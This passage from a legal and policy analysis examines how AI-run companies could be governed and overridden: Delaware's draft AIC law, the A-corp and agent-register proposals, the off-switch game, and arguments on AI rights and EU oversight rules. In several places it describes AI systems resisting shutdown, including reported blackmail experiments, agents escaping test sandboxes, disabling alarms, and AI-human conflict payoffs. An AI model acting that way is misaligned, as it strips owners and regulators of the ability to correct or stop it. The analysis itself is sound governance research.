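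The draft would give the Secretary of State unusually broad power to stop an AIC. She could suspend or expel a participant immediately, and order its AIC to dissolve, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the law, was about to do so, or was harming Delaware's residents. The owner could appeal only to the committee that she chairs. She would not need to go to court, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that officials can "ask the Court of Chancery" to dissolve an AIC. The attorney general or a creditor could also apply to the court.

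Dissolving an AIC would not turn off its agent, so applicants must swear that they have the "technical and operational ability to terminate" it, and describe what they would do in an emergency. This comes close to the off switch that Kargieman wanted in Argentina. The committee would judge the written plan, but the draft does not require anyone to test the switch.

That omission matters more after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, replies that those were technical sandboxes and Delaware's is a legal one. He likens the difference to that between a firewall and a fire code, and says nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. That is a fair answer to people who confuse the two, but a legal sandbox still relies on someone being technically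 able to stop the agent, just as a fire code relies on working alarms, which fire inspectors test for that reason.

The owner has complete control over the agent but only awkward ways to override its individual decisions. It can retrain the agent, replace it or dissolve the AIC. It cannot simply cancel one contract, because the draft reserves management for the agent and does not let the operating agreement change this. An owner that switches the agent off must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days, or a court can dissolve the AIC. Captioner's owner could use that time to take the videos down, but it could not keep a human manager permanently.

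Under the draft, only the owner can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, so an agent could not use the courts on its own initiative to resist the state. The promoters seem to have overlooked this exception to the agent's authority. They write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz also told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits. The draft also reserves the legislature's right to amend or repeal the law for existing AICs, which avoids the problem that New Hampshire had with Dartmouth College.

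### Norm Ai, Delaware and the bill's prospects

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a public-private partnership, "led by Norm Ai", to develop the framework for industry's use of AICs. The company's exact role is unclear. Zeberkiewicz, of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, drafted the bill for Callahan's subcommittee, of which Nay is not a member. Griffith told Delaware Public Media that the subcommittee's work was separate from the Secretary of State's. In September the state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. Delaware Public Media later reported that the state had paid Nomos AI Inc, Norm Ai's legal name, $10,000 for consulting that month.

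The payment is small, but Norm Ai has a larger commercial interest. It encodes laws and regulations into AI systems, and companies would have more reason to buy that service if a state gave them legal benefits for running a business through a supervised agent. In a paper obtained by WHYY, the firm's executives acknowledge that agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable" in all situations.

Delaware also has a financial interest in AICs. According to Spotlight Delaware, more than two million companies pay the state over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new type of entity "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki argued in 2018 that competition for this kind of income would stop states from restricting companies run by software. Delaware's proposal supports his argument, although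 its restrictions are tighter than he might have expected.

They are also optional, because the draft adds a new type of company and leaves Delaware's law on ordinary LLCs as it is. A founder who disliked the capital rules, the log and the Secretary's powers could put an agent in charge of an LLC instead, if Bayern is right that the law allows it. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY. It would at least give cautious companies legal certainty, but less cautious companies need an outside override more.

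At the end of October, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for all documents about the draft by 9 November. Comer was concerned that the AIC could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts. Meyer noted that the letter had come days before an election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Legislators could take up the bill when they return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

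### The A-corp and the problem of counting AI agents

Delaware's draft assumes that everyone knows which agent manages which company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think identifying the agent responsible will often be the hardest question. They imagine a man who lets Claude improve his slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a model from another company and send small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist, the log lists a version of Claude that nobody recognises, and every company involved denies responsibility.

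Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. The "thin" problem is to connect an act to a human, such as the man, another user or someone at a software company. Banks solve a similar problem when they check who their customers are. The "thick" problem is to identify the AI agents themselves as distinct, lasting units with consistent goals. The seventeen copies might count as one agent because they are identical, or as seventeen because each has its own task and memory.

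They think the law needs thick identity because punishing people will not be enough. If a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, the law may punish the company for poor supervision, but it also needs a way to punish the employee, who knew of the plan and could most easily have abandoned it. An AI agent can likewise do something that even a careful owner could not have predicted. A penalty that made it harder for the agent to achieve its goals might deter it, but only if it fell on the right agent.

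Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that would have human owners and AI managers. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, which would work like a company seal that nobody can forge. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could let other agents use it for limited purposes, such as buying supplies up to $500. A contract or payment without the certificate would have no legal effect for the A-corp.

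The certificate is meant to solve the thin problem. The law would require identifiable human owners, so anyone could trace a certified act to them. Owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

Certification solves the problem for contracts and payments, because the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. It helps much less with accidents and crimes. An agent can break into a router or post somebody else's video without a certificate, and the A-corp's owner could then argue that the act was not the A-corp's. The law would have to counter this by making the A-corp responsible for everything its agents do, which again raises the question of which agents belong to it.

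For the thick problem, Arbel and colleagues rely on the agents' own interests. Every agent needs resources, above all computing power, and A-corps would own those resources. A managing agent would therefore give the certificate only to agents that share its goals, because any other agent might spend the money on something else. It would audit its subordinates for the same reason. A-corps that did this badly would lose their money and disappear. Those that survived would each behave like a single agent, and the law could count and punish A-corps without deciding how many AI systems were inside them.

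### Whether an A-corp would fear a penalty

The argument assumes only that AI systems pursue goals consistently and need money for them, not that they are conscious. Some agents already behave this way for long enough to run a small business. But the incentives have several weaknesses.

A penalty cannot take more than the A-corp has. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million has a plan with a 10 per cent chance of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 (10 per cent of $5 million), but the A-corp's expected loss is only $100,000 (10 per cent of $1 million). A $200,000 safeguard that removed the risk would cost less than the expected harm but more than the A-corp's expected loss, so the A-corp would do better to skip it. The more rational the managing agent is, the more reliably it will make that choice. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers charged careless A-corps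 more.

Penalties also do little to deter an agent that has nearly finished its task. If Captioner's agent had instructions to maximise revenue by 31 December, a fine the following March would not reduce the revenue it was told to maximise. Competition does not necessarily favour agents that obey the law either. It removes A-corps that waste money, but it also rewards those that break the law without being caught, as it does with human businesses.

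The most serious difficulty is that an AI agent running an A-corp may resist being overridden by its owner. AI safety researchers have long worried that an agent with almost any goal will try to acquire resources, because resources are useful for so many goals. Arbel and colleagues accept this premise and rely on it, since an agent that wants resources can be influenced by the threat of losing them. But an agent that guards its A-corp against everyone with different goals may also guard it against its owner. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. These experiments support their case for incentives by showing that a system may act to protect its goals, but they also suggest that it might respond to a threatened penalty by resisting the people who impose it.

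So an A-corp's incentives could add to human control but could not replace it. The owner would need to be able to withdraw the certificate without the agent's help, and banks and computing companies would need to stop accepting it as soon as the owner withdrew it, so that the agent would gain nothing by keeping a copy.

Arbel and colleagues present the A-corp as the reverse of LoPucki's view that companies run by software would mainly be useful for crime. They do not expect enough agents and their users to adopt it voluntarily, because anyone who might be liable for an agent benefits if its acts are hard to trace. They therefore want to make it a condition of access to important resources, including American markets and computing power. This would also reduce the advantage of registering in a lax jurisdiction, but would require far more regulation than Delaware is planning.

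### Werbach's register of agents

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, would register agents themselves and persuade people to join by offering benefits. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels:

| Level | What the agent's operator does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Registers the agent | The agent gets a unique identifier |
| Standard | Registers it with a defined set of attributes | It becomes a recognised legal object with some legal protections, including limited liability as an incentive |
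| Full | Also posts a surety bond and adopts terms for disputes | Money and a procedure are available if something goes wrong |

A unique identifier works like a car's number plate, which helps people find out whom to ask about an accident but does not prevent one. It is less reliable for software. If Captioner's agent makes ten copies of itself and they all use its number, nobody can tell from it which copy leaked the videos. If each copy needs its own number, an agent that makes copies every minute will overload the register. Arbel and colleagues argue that identifiers of this kind could solve the thin problem but not the thick one. The thin problem is the one that matters to customers who want compensation.

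The bond is the more useful part. A surety bond is a promise by a third party, often an insurer, to pay claims up to a fixed sum if the buyer does not. Werbach would have operators post the bond through a smart contract. Agents could not spend the bond, so it would help in a case like Copperline's, where they could empty the company's bank accounts before a court reached judgment. Captioner's customers would be much better off with a $200,000 bond than with a claim on its £30,000.

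Full registration also requires a Ricardian contract, a document that people can read as an ordinary agreement and software can process. It would contain the procedure for resolving disputes, and the bond could pay out once someone had decided the case. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. The employee in the leaked video never did, so she would need a separate right to claim against the bond. The smart contract would also have to carry out any court ruling that overturned the original decision. Otherwise, its operators would have recreated one of the problems of Tornado Cash.

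In Werbach's scheme, a court could remove limited liability from an operator that abused it. He thinks registration would give insurers the information they need to price the risks of agents, and that affordable insurance would attract more operators to the scheme without government compulsion. This is plausible for firms whose customers demand insurance, but not for someone who releases an agent to avoid responsibility.

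### An AI company under a human-controlled parent

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes using an existing structure, the corporate group. An AI system would run an "operating company" with a limited purpose, and people would control a holding company above it, which would bear ultimate liability. A trial using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

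Override is simpler here than with the A-corp, because a holding company that owned all of Captioner would have a shareholder's ordinary powers over it from the first day. It would not have to persuade the agent to cooperate, though it would still need the passwords. Some countries would also require the operating company to have a human director. German law, for instance, allows only humans to be managing directors of a limited company, so a person would hold the post while the AI system in effect ran the business.

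Company law does not normally make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts, so the holding company would be liable only if it gave a guarantee or the law imposed one. Brensing describes the holding company's responsibility as "ultimate human liability", but its human owners would usually have limited liability too. If the holding company had no assets except its shares in Captioner, its guarantee would be worthless once Captioner failed.

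Brensing also discusses a similar American design by Okuno and Okuno, who would use a series LLC, a company divided into compartments with separate assets and debts. The main company would run the AI model, and each use of the model would have its own compartment. A victim could normally collect only the money in one compartment. Zucca sees the same problem in splitting a business among many AI entities.

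Brensing, who runs the AGI Rights Project, prefers cooperation between people and AI systems to one-sided control. His structure does not depend on that view, because a parent company could use the structure simply to keep the power to dismiss its agent.

### A company with $1 million that causes $5 million of harm

Suppose an AI agent runs a company called Frostline, which stores medicines in a refrigerated warehouse and has $1 million. To save electricity, the agent turns down the cooling overnight and ruins $5 million worth of a distributor's vaccines. Frostline is at fault and has no voluntary insurance. The distributor can claim Frostline's $1 million under any of the four schemes, but who pays the other $4 million depends on which scheme applies.

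| Scheme | Who might pay the other $4 million | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | The owner, if the duty to add capital covers this loss or an exception to the shield applies | The owner, the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery |
| A-corp | The human owners, if they could reasonably have prevented the loss | The owners, if they can withdraw the certificate, or a court that seizes the A-corp's resources |
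| Argentine government's draft | The managers, if they were at fault | The managers, or a court |
| Argentine deputies' bill | An insurer, if the insurance rule covers Frostline, or those who left the compliance officer's post vacant for too long | The managers, or a court |

Delaware law is unclear here. If Frostline was adequately capitalised on the night of the accident, the liability shield seems to protect its owner, and the distributor loses $4 million. The distributor could reply that $1 million was too little for a warehouse holding $5 million of other people's vaccines. If a court agreed, the distributor could try to show that Frostline was merely its owner's tool.

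It also has a more direct argument, because the owner must keep adding capital and the draft lets creditors enforce that duty. Frostline now has liabilities of $5 million, so with a minimum of $250,000 it needs assets of more than $5.25 million. It has $1 million, so its owner would have to add at least $4.25 million, which is enough to pay the distributor in full.

On that reading, the duty to add capital would remove most of the liability shield. The owner would point to another clause, under which it is not liable for an AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the owner. It might also dissolve Frostline the next morning and argue that it has no duty to add capital to a dissolved company. The legislature could settle this with a sentence specifying whether the duty covers large accidental losses. According to Jenkins (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton has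 also questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection.

The $1 million could also shrink, because the draft requires an AIC to reimburse its owner for most of the lawsuits in which the owner is sued in that role. If Frostline's owner spent $300,000 defending itself against the distributor, it could claim that sum from Frostline and compete with the distributor for the remaining money.

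Under the A-corp design, who bears the loss depends on what the owner could have done. If Frostline's owner ignored a temperature alarm on her phone for six hours, she would probably have to pay the $4 million, assuming she had it. If the agent had switched the alarm off and she had no reason to suspect this, the distributor would bear the loss. Arbel and colleagues would hope that the prospect of losing $1 million had made the agent more careful, but that prospect is no stronger a deterrent to a $5 million accident than to a $1 million one.

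A manager under the Argentine government's draft would be in a similar position to the A-corp's owner, but with some extra protection for business decisions made in good faith. The deputies' bill offers the best chance of full payment, if its insurance rule applies to Frostline and the policy covers $5 million.

Delaware has the quickest legal means of stopping the agent, since the Secretary of State could act the same day without going to court. But she would have to know about the fault, and the vaccines would be spoiled by morning. Under any of the four schemes, the person best placed to save them would be someone at Frostline or its owner who received the alarm and could restart the cooling without the agent's permission. Delaware's draft requires the owner to be able to terminate the agent, but not to have anyone on duty at night.

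## Whether humans should always hold an override

A night-shift worker with the power to restart Frostline's cooling could have saved $5 million worth of vaccines. On another night, the same worker might misread a thermometer and switch off cooling that was working. An override helps only if the people who hold it improve on the agent's decisions, which is harder when the agent is better.

### What a veto is worth

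*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure whether the action it is considering would achieve that. It has three options. It can go ahead without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

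Suppose Captioner's agent is considering whether to post a customer's video as a public sample. There is a 70 per cent chance that the customer would welcome the publicity, which would make the post worth +10. There is a 30 per cent chance that the video is confidential, which would make it worth −20. If the agent posts without asking, the expected value is:

(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = 7 − 6 = 1

Now suppose the founder has a veto and always knows which videos are confidential. She allows the good posts and blocks the bad ones, so the expected value rises to 7. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the post is good or bad, the expected value is:

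7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, so the founder could be wrong four times out of ten and still do some good.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities are right, that the founder sees every proposal before the agent acts, and that the time she spends reviewing can be ignored. It also assumes that she is as likely to block a good post as to allow a bad one. If she approves everything, she blocks no posts, good or bad, so the expected value is 1, the same as if she had no veto. The automation complacency that the Law Commission describes makes people more likely to approve everything.

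The same method works for other agents, with G as the expected benefit (7 in the example) and L as the expected harm (6). If the action is worth taking at all, a veto helps when *e* is below L / (G + L).

| What the agent's action might bring | G | L | A veto helps if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | 7 | 6 | 46% of the time |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% of the time |
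| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −900 | 9.9 | 9 | 48% of the time |

As an agent becomes more reliable, its overseer must also become more reliable for oversight to help, unless the agent's rare mistakes are disastrous. A law requiring a person to approve every invoice would probably make a good agent perform worse, but it would be much easier to defend giving a person the final say over the temperature of a vaccine store.

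### Why an agent might keep its off switch

In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, so the value of the human's veto also gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action would help or harm the human. In the example, the gain is 7 − 1 = 6.

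The incentive disappears if the robot is certain what the human wants and thinks she might make a mistake. Sometimes that is the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot will be hard to correct if it is wrongly certain, and of little use if it is too unsure. The researchers also assume that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

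Their calculations for humans who make mistakes assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make them mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions usually unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

The most important assumption for Captioner is that the agent is trying to serve people. If it is instructed only to maximise orders, the founder's veto is still worth 6 to her and her customers but nothing to the agent, which would get more orders without it. This is a good reason to make an override compulsory, because an agent that needs one may have no reason of its own to preserve it.

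### Punishment, voters and wealth

A second argument for a compulsory override is that the law has few other ways to influence an AI system. Brakel says nobody knows whether taking money from one works like a fine, or whether threatening to switch it off works like the threat of prison. Salib and Goldstein add in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that a penalty has no extra effect on a system that already expects its owner to delete it.

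The law could punish the owner instead, but the law professor Hadfield (2024) predicts in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* that courts will struggle to hold people responsible for everything their agents do. Courts usually ask what a person should have foreseen, and agents do things nobody foresaw. If neither the agent nor its owner fears a penalty, the remaining option is to stop the agent, which prevents further harm but does not compensate anyone for harm already done.

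The democratic argument is that people should be able to change the rules they live under. An organisation that nobody could override would keep following its founder's instructions long after she and everyone who agreed with her had died. The law already limits this kind of control, and in England a private trust can normally tie up property for no more than 125 years. Brakel also points out that "one person, one vote" depends on nobody being able to mass-produce persons, while an AI system can be copied thousands of times overnight. He cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of American voters said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11 per cent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

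The poll suggests that a legislature that gave up control would be acting without public support, although it cannot settle what the law should be. The democratic argument supports an override for courts and legislatures more strongly than one for owners, because owners such as Captioner's founder are not elected.

The last argument concerns wealth, which a company run by an agent could keep accumulating because it need not pay dividends, retire or divide its fortune among heirs. If Captioner's £30,000 grew by 10 per cent a year for 50 years, it would become about £3.5 million. At 20 per cent, which very few businesses sustain for that long, it would become about £273 million. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems with property could spend it on computing power to improve themselves, on weapons or on political influence.

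A court would still have the legal power to close such a company, but officials might by then depend on it, as Parliament did on the East India Company. Large human companies also gain political influence, so this is partly an argument for taxes and competition law. However, a human company's owners eventually want to spend some of the money. An override would be easiest to use early, while the organisation was small and closing it would hurt few people.

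### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that unlimited human control could itself be dangerous. They are concerned with future AI systems that have goals people do not share, can plan strategically and are powerful enough to have some chance of defeating their owners. The law treats such a system as property. Its owner will want to replace it with one that serves her better. The system will have a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once deleted, and each side will have a reason to act first.

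They represent this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". A human attack includes shutting the AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it, so the strongest kinds of override count as attacks. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

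Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

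Salib and Goldstein find that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down would be an unreliable way to prevent conflict with humans. In their model of such a right, owners would still make the AIs work almost entirely for human purposes, but would treat them well enough that the AIs got a payoff of 1,500 from obeying, compared with 1,000 from fighting. Humans would get 3,500. Both sides would then have a reason to keep the peace, but a small change in the payoffs could remove it. If a successful lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to satisfy the AIs, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also doubt that humans would respect a right that required such a large sacrifice.

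Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that benefit both sides. AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully damaged them or their property. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. So neither side has a reason to attack as long as it expects the other to keep trading.

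### Whether trade would keep the peace

The model favours peace only if both sides expect to keep trading for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that trading ends for good, the expected total at 3 per trade is 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, however long the two sides hope to continue. An immediate attack worth 5,000 would then be better. The risk would have to be below 0.06 per cent per trade for peace to be the better choice. More valuable trades would make this condition easier to meet, but each side would still have to expect a lasting peace before it had a reason to keep one.

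Trust matters too, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first. If peaceful trade were worth 5,001 to each side, each would need to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other would cooperate. If it were worth 10,000, about 17 per cent would be enough. Salib and Goldstein recognise that both cooperation and conflict remain possible, and see a grant of rights partly as a signal that people intend to cooperate. The signal would be more convincing if the rights were hard to repeal, but that would also make a mistake harder to correct.

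People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that a better worker can still gain by hiring a worse one. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, giving up $500 in fees. An accountant would take twice as long but charge only $300, so the lawyer saves money by hiring the accountant. Similarly, an AI system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it might do better to take the energy and let people die. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger. Their plan for peace therefore depends on AI systems not running short of energy, which is a concern because they use a great deal of electricity.

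The evidence from humans that trade promotes peace is encouraging but mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All these cases involve humans, who have similar needs and similar reasons to fear war.

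Even if the theory is right, it does not yet apply to a firm like Captioner. Salib and Goldstein classify current AI systems as "low-power", meaning that people can reliably control them whatever their goals. An owner who can switch an agent off does not need a peace agreement with it. Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights could make some AI systems more dangerous by giving them resources, although they expect rights to reduce the risk overall. For low-power systems, the safer course is to keep the override and make sure it works.

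Their argument does raise a good question about who should hold the override. When a company shuts down a powerful AI system, the company benefits from a better replacement, but everyone bears the risk that the system will fight back. Owners may therefore use a drastic override too readily. This is a reason to have a public body supervise the override's use rather than to abolish it.

### If an AI system can suffer

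Another objection is that shutting down an AI system might wrong it if it has moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether a being must also be able to feel pleasure or pain, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Some members of the public have already decided that AI systems can be wronged. Brakel reports that campaigners called it cruel when OpenAI replaced its 4o model in early 2026, and that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their grief was real and shows their attachment to the models, but it isn't evidence that the models felt anything.

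Salib and Goldstein think that the law should avoid the question of moral status and base AI rights on behaviour, which people can observe. They add that contract and property rights would help any AI system that did have moral status, because it could use them to pursue whatever was good for it. This approach is politically convenient, since people rarely make large sacrifices for other species. But it protects a system only if people have something to fear or gain from that system. A weak system that suffered and had nothing to sell would be as unprotected as a factory-farmed chicken.

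If an AI had moral status, that would matter most for how people used an override. Pausing an agent and keeping its software and memory stops the video leak just as well as deleting it, and does the agent much less harm, if it can be harmed at all. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it had released to the public. A rule of pausing first and deleting later, if ever, would cost little and also protect people by preserving the evidence.

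Even if an AI agent had moral status, that would not entitle it to keep its company. Captioner's human founder has moral status, and a court can still wind up her company, freeze its account and bar her from running another. A legislature could protect an AI system from cruelty without changing the courts' powers over companies.

### Owners and governments who abuse the override

An override can also give too much power to the person who holds it. Captioner's founder could order the agent to invent invoices, or wipe its memory the day before an investigator arrived. The risk is greater in a government. An official who wants to punish an opponent illegally needs employees willing to do it, and some will refuse or tell a journalist, which an agent that obeyed every order would not do.

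In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". They propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Agents would remain loyal to their users within limits such as the core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Suing the people responsible is a weaker safeguard in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that before agents receive government power, someone should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to.

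O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier writers imagined, because AI systems can already read statutes and court rulings and reason about them fairly reliably. A future agent could look up the law, notice when it changed and consult a lawyer about a hard case.

The proposal does not make the agent a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the proposal's central idea as "legal actorship" without legal personhood and compares it to entities in Spanish law that lack legal personality. In Spain, for example, an inheritance that no heir has accepted yet can owe tax. An agent could likewise have a duty not to commit fraud without being able to own the money it handled. This resembles Kurki's idea of personhood that consists of burdens alone, although O'Keefe and colleagues avoid the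 label.

An agent that can refuse its owner's orders need not weaken human control, because refusing to act is different from refusing to stop. A law-following agent could decline to invent invoices and still let the founder switch it off. The power to stop an agent is also harder to abuse than the power to command it, but a government could still abuse it by switching off the agents that ran an opposition newspaper.

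Law-following could even strengthen the override. If a court ordered Captioner's agent to hand over its passwords to a receiver, an agent designed to obey the law should comply, even though no judge can imprison it. But this depends on the design having worked. The agent that people would most need to stop, one that had learned to ignore its instructions, might ignore the law as well.

Requiring agents to follow the law would not prevent every mistake either. Posting a customer's video might only breach a contract, which may fall outside the laws that O'Keefe and colleagues mainly have in mind. An agent can also lose all its owner's money legally. Agents would therefore still need an override for bad decisions, as well as legal duties to keep whoever holds the override from using them for crime.

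### Limited rights under a court's supervision

Rights and an override are compatible in principle. The blog Future of Citizenship argues that the law could subject AI systems to a compulsory shut-off if the process were transparent, fair and open to independent review, and asks, "we put humans in jail all the time, why not AI?" Hadfield similarly proposes registering agents and requiring a responsible person for each, or giving agents their own legal status and enough assets to pay damages. Courts could then give them orders or stop them from doing business, as they can with companies.

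Salib and Goldstein would also keep some control over AI systems by letting the law stop recognising a system's contracts and property if it used its resources to become more able to harm people. They think giving an AI system rights to improve itself, copy itself without oversight or keep its workings private would probably make people less safe. If AI systems lacked comprehensive privacy rights, inspectors could look for the misconduct that would justify an override.

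The law could divide the powers over an organisation like Captioner according to how much damage each could do:

| Power | Who could use it | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The owner or a regulator, immediately | A court reviews the pause within days |
| Reverse a decision or replace the agent | The owner, or a person whom the court appoints | The agent refuses illegal orders and keeps its records |
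| Dissolve the organisation or delete the agent | A court, after a hearing | The court hears the organisation's side and pays its creditors first |

The pause has to come before the hearing, because an agent could post hundreds of videos while lawyers exchanged letters. American courts have allowed regulators to act before a hearing in emergencies, as in the case of the savings association. To discourage needless pauses, the law could adopt a rule from English courts, which normally require anyone seeking an urgent injunction to promise to pay for the losses it causes if it turns out to be unjustified.

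In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI system with its own goals has a reason to keep trading only if the risk of losing everything is very small. That risk is large if an owner can delete the system on a whim, but much smaller for a well-behaved system if a court dissolves organisations only for serious misconduct. By their reasoning, a predictable override should therefore damage the incentive for peace less than an unlimited one.

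Property rights might also keep an agent's money within reach of the courts. An agent that expects a bank to protect its savings has less reason to move them into the cryptocurrency ether, and a court can freeze a bank account. This works only until the agent expects the court to rule against it, so somebody must be able to freeze the account without warning.

Courts can also make mistakes or come under political pressure, and no procedure helps if the switch does not work. A legislature that wanted to grant limited rights could protect itself by granting them for a fixed term and renewing them only after a successful test of the switch.

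### An international ban

One country's override rules would have little effect on an organisation registered in another. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has suggested that wholly autonomous corporations may have to be banned internationally. Future of Citizenship notes that Harari has called for a global ban on legal personhood for AI, but warns that "global bans are hard".

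Captioner could comply with a ban on AI personhood, as it could with the laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee, but a ban on wholly autonomous corporations would apply to it once nobody could overrule the agent. The second ban would therefore amount to a worldwide requirement for a human override, and its drafters would face Wyoming's problem of defining control. They could solve it by requiring a named person who had the means to stop the agent and had recently shown that those means worked.

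A ban would also require nearly every country to join, because Bayern's construction needs only one permissive place to register. Inspectors would have trouble finding violations, since a company that secretly follows an agent's every instruction looks much like one with a decisive human manager. Financial pressure would probably be the best means of enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, already names countries with weak rules against money laundering, and its members tell their banks to treat business with the worst offenders as high-risk or to restrict it. Governments could treat a country that registered uncontrollable companies the same way. That would put pressure on registries and banks, but it would not affect an agent that had no company and paid a willing host in ether.

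Salib and Goldstein likewise think a broader ban, on creating powerful AI systems before anyone knows how to make them safe, might be wise if it were feasible. But they see political, strategic and practical obstacles, so they ask what the law should do if such systems appear anyway. A ban on wholly autonomous corporations would be most feasible now, while few if any exist and no government depends on their taxes.

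## Mandatory human oversight and the agent incidents of 2026

A country can require human control of AI systems used on its territory without an international ban. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This is the leading legal duty of its kind, but it does not apply yet, and it would not cover most businesses like Captioner.

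### What the overseer must be able to do

The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces with the changes of 2026, lists five abilities. The person overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
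- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

The last two cover both overriding a decision and shutting the system down, whereas Delaware's draft for AI-run companies requires only the ability to shut the agent down. But Article 14 requires each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not normally require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for the police and border officials.

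Article 14 binds the "provider", which develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for the "deployer", which uses the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator.

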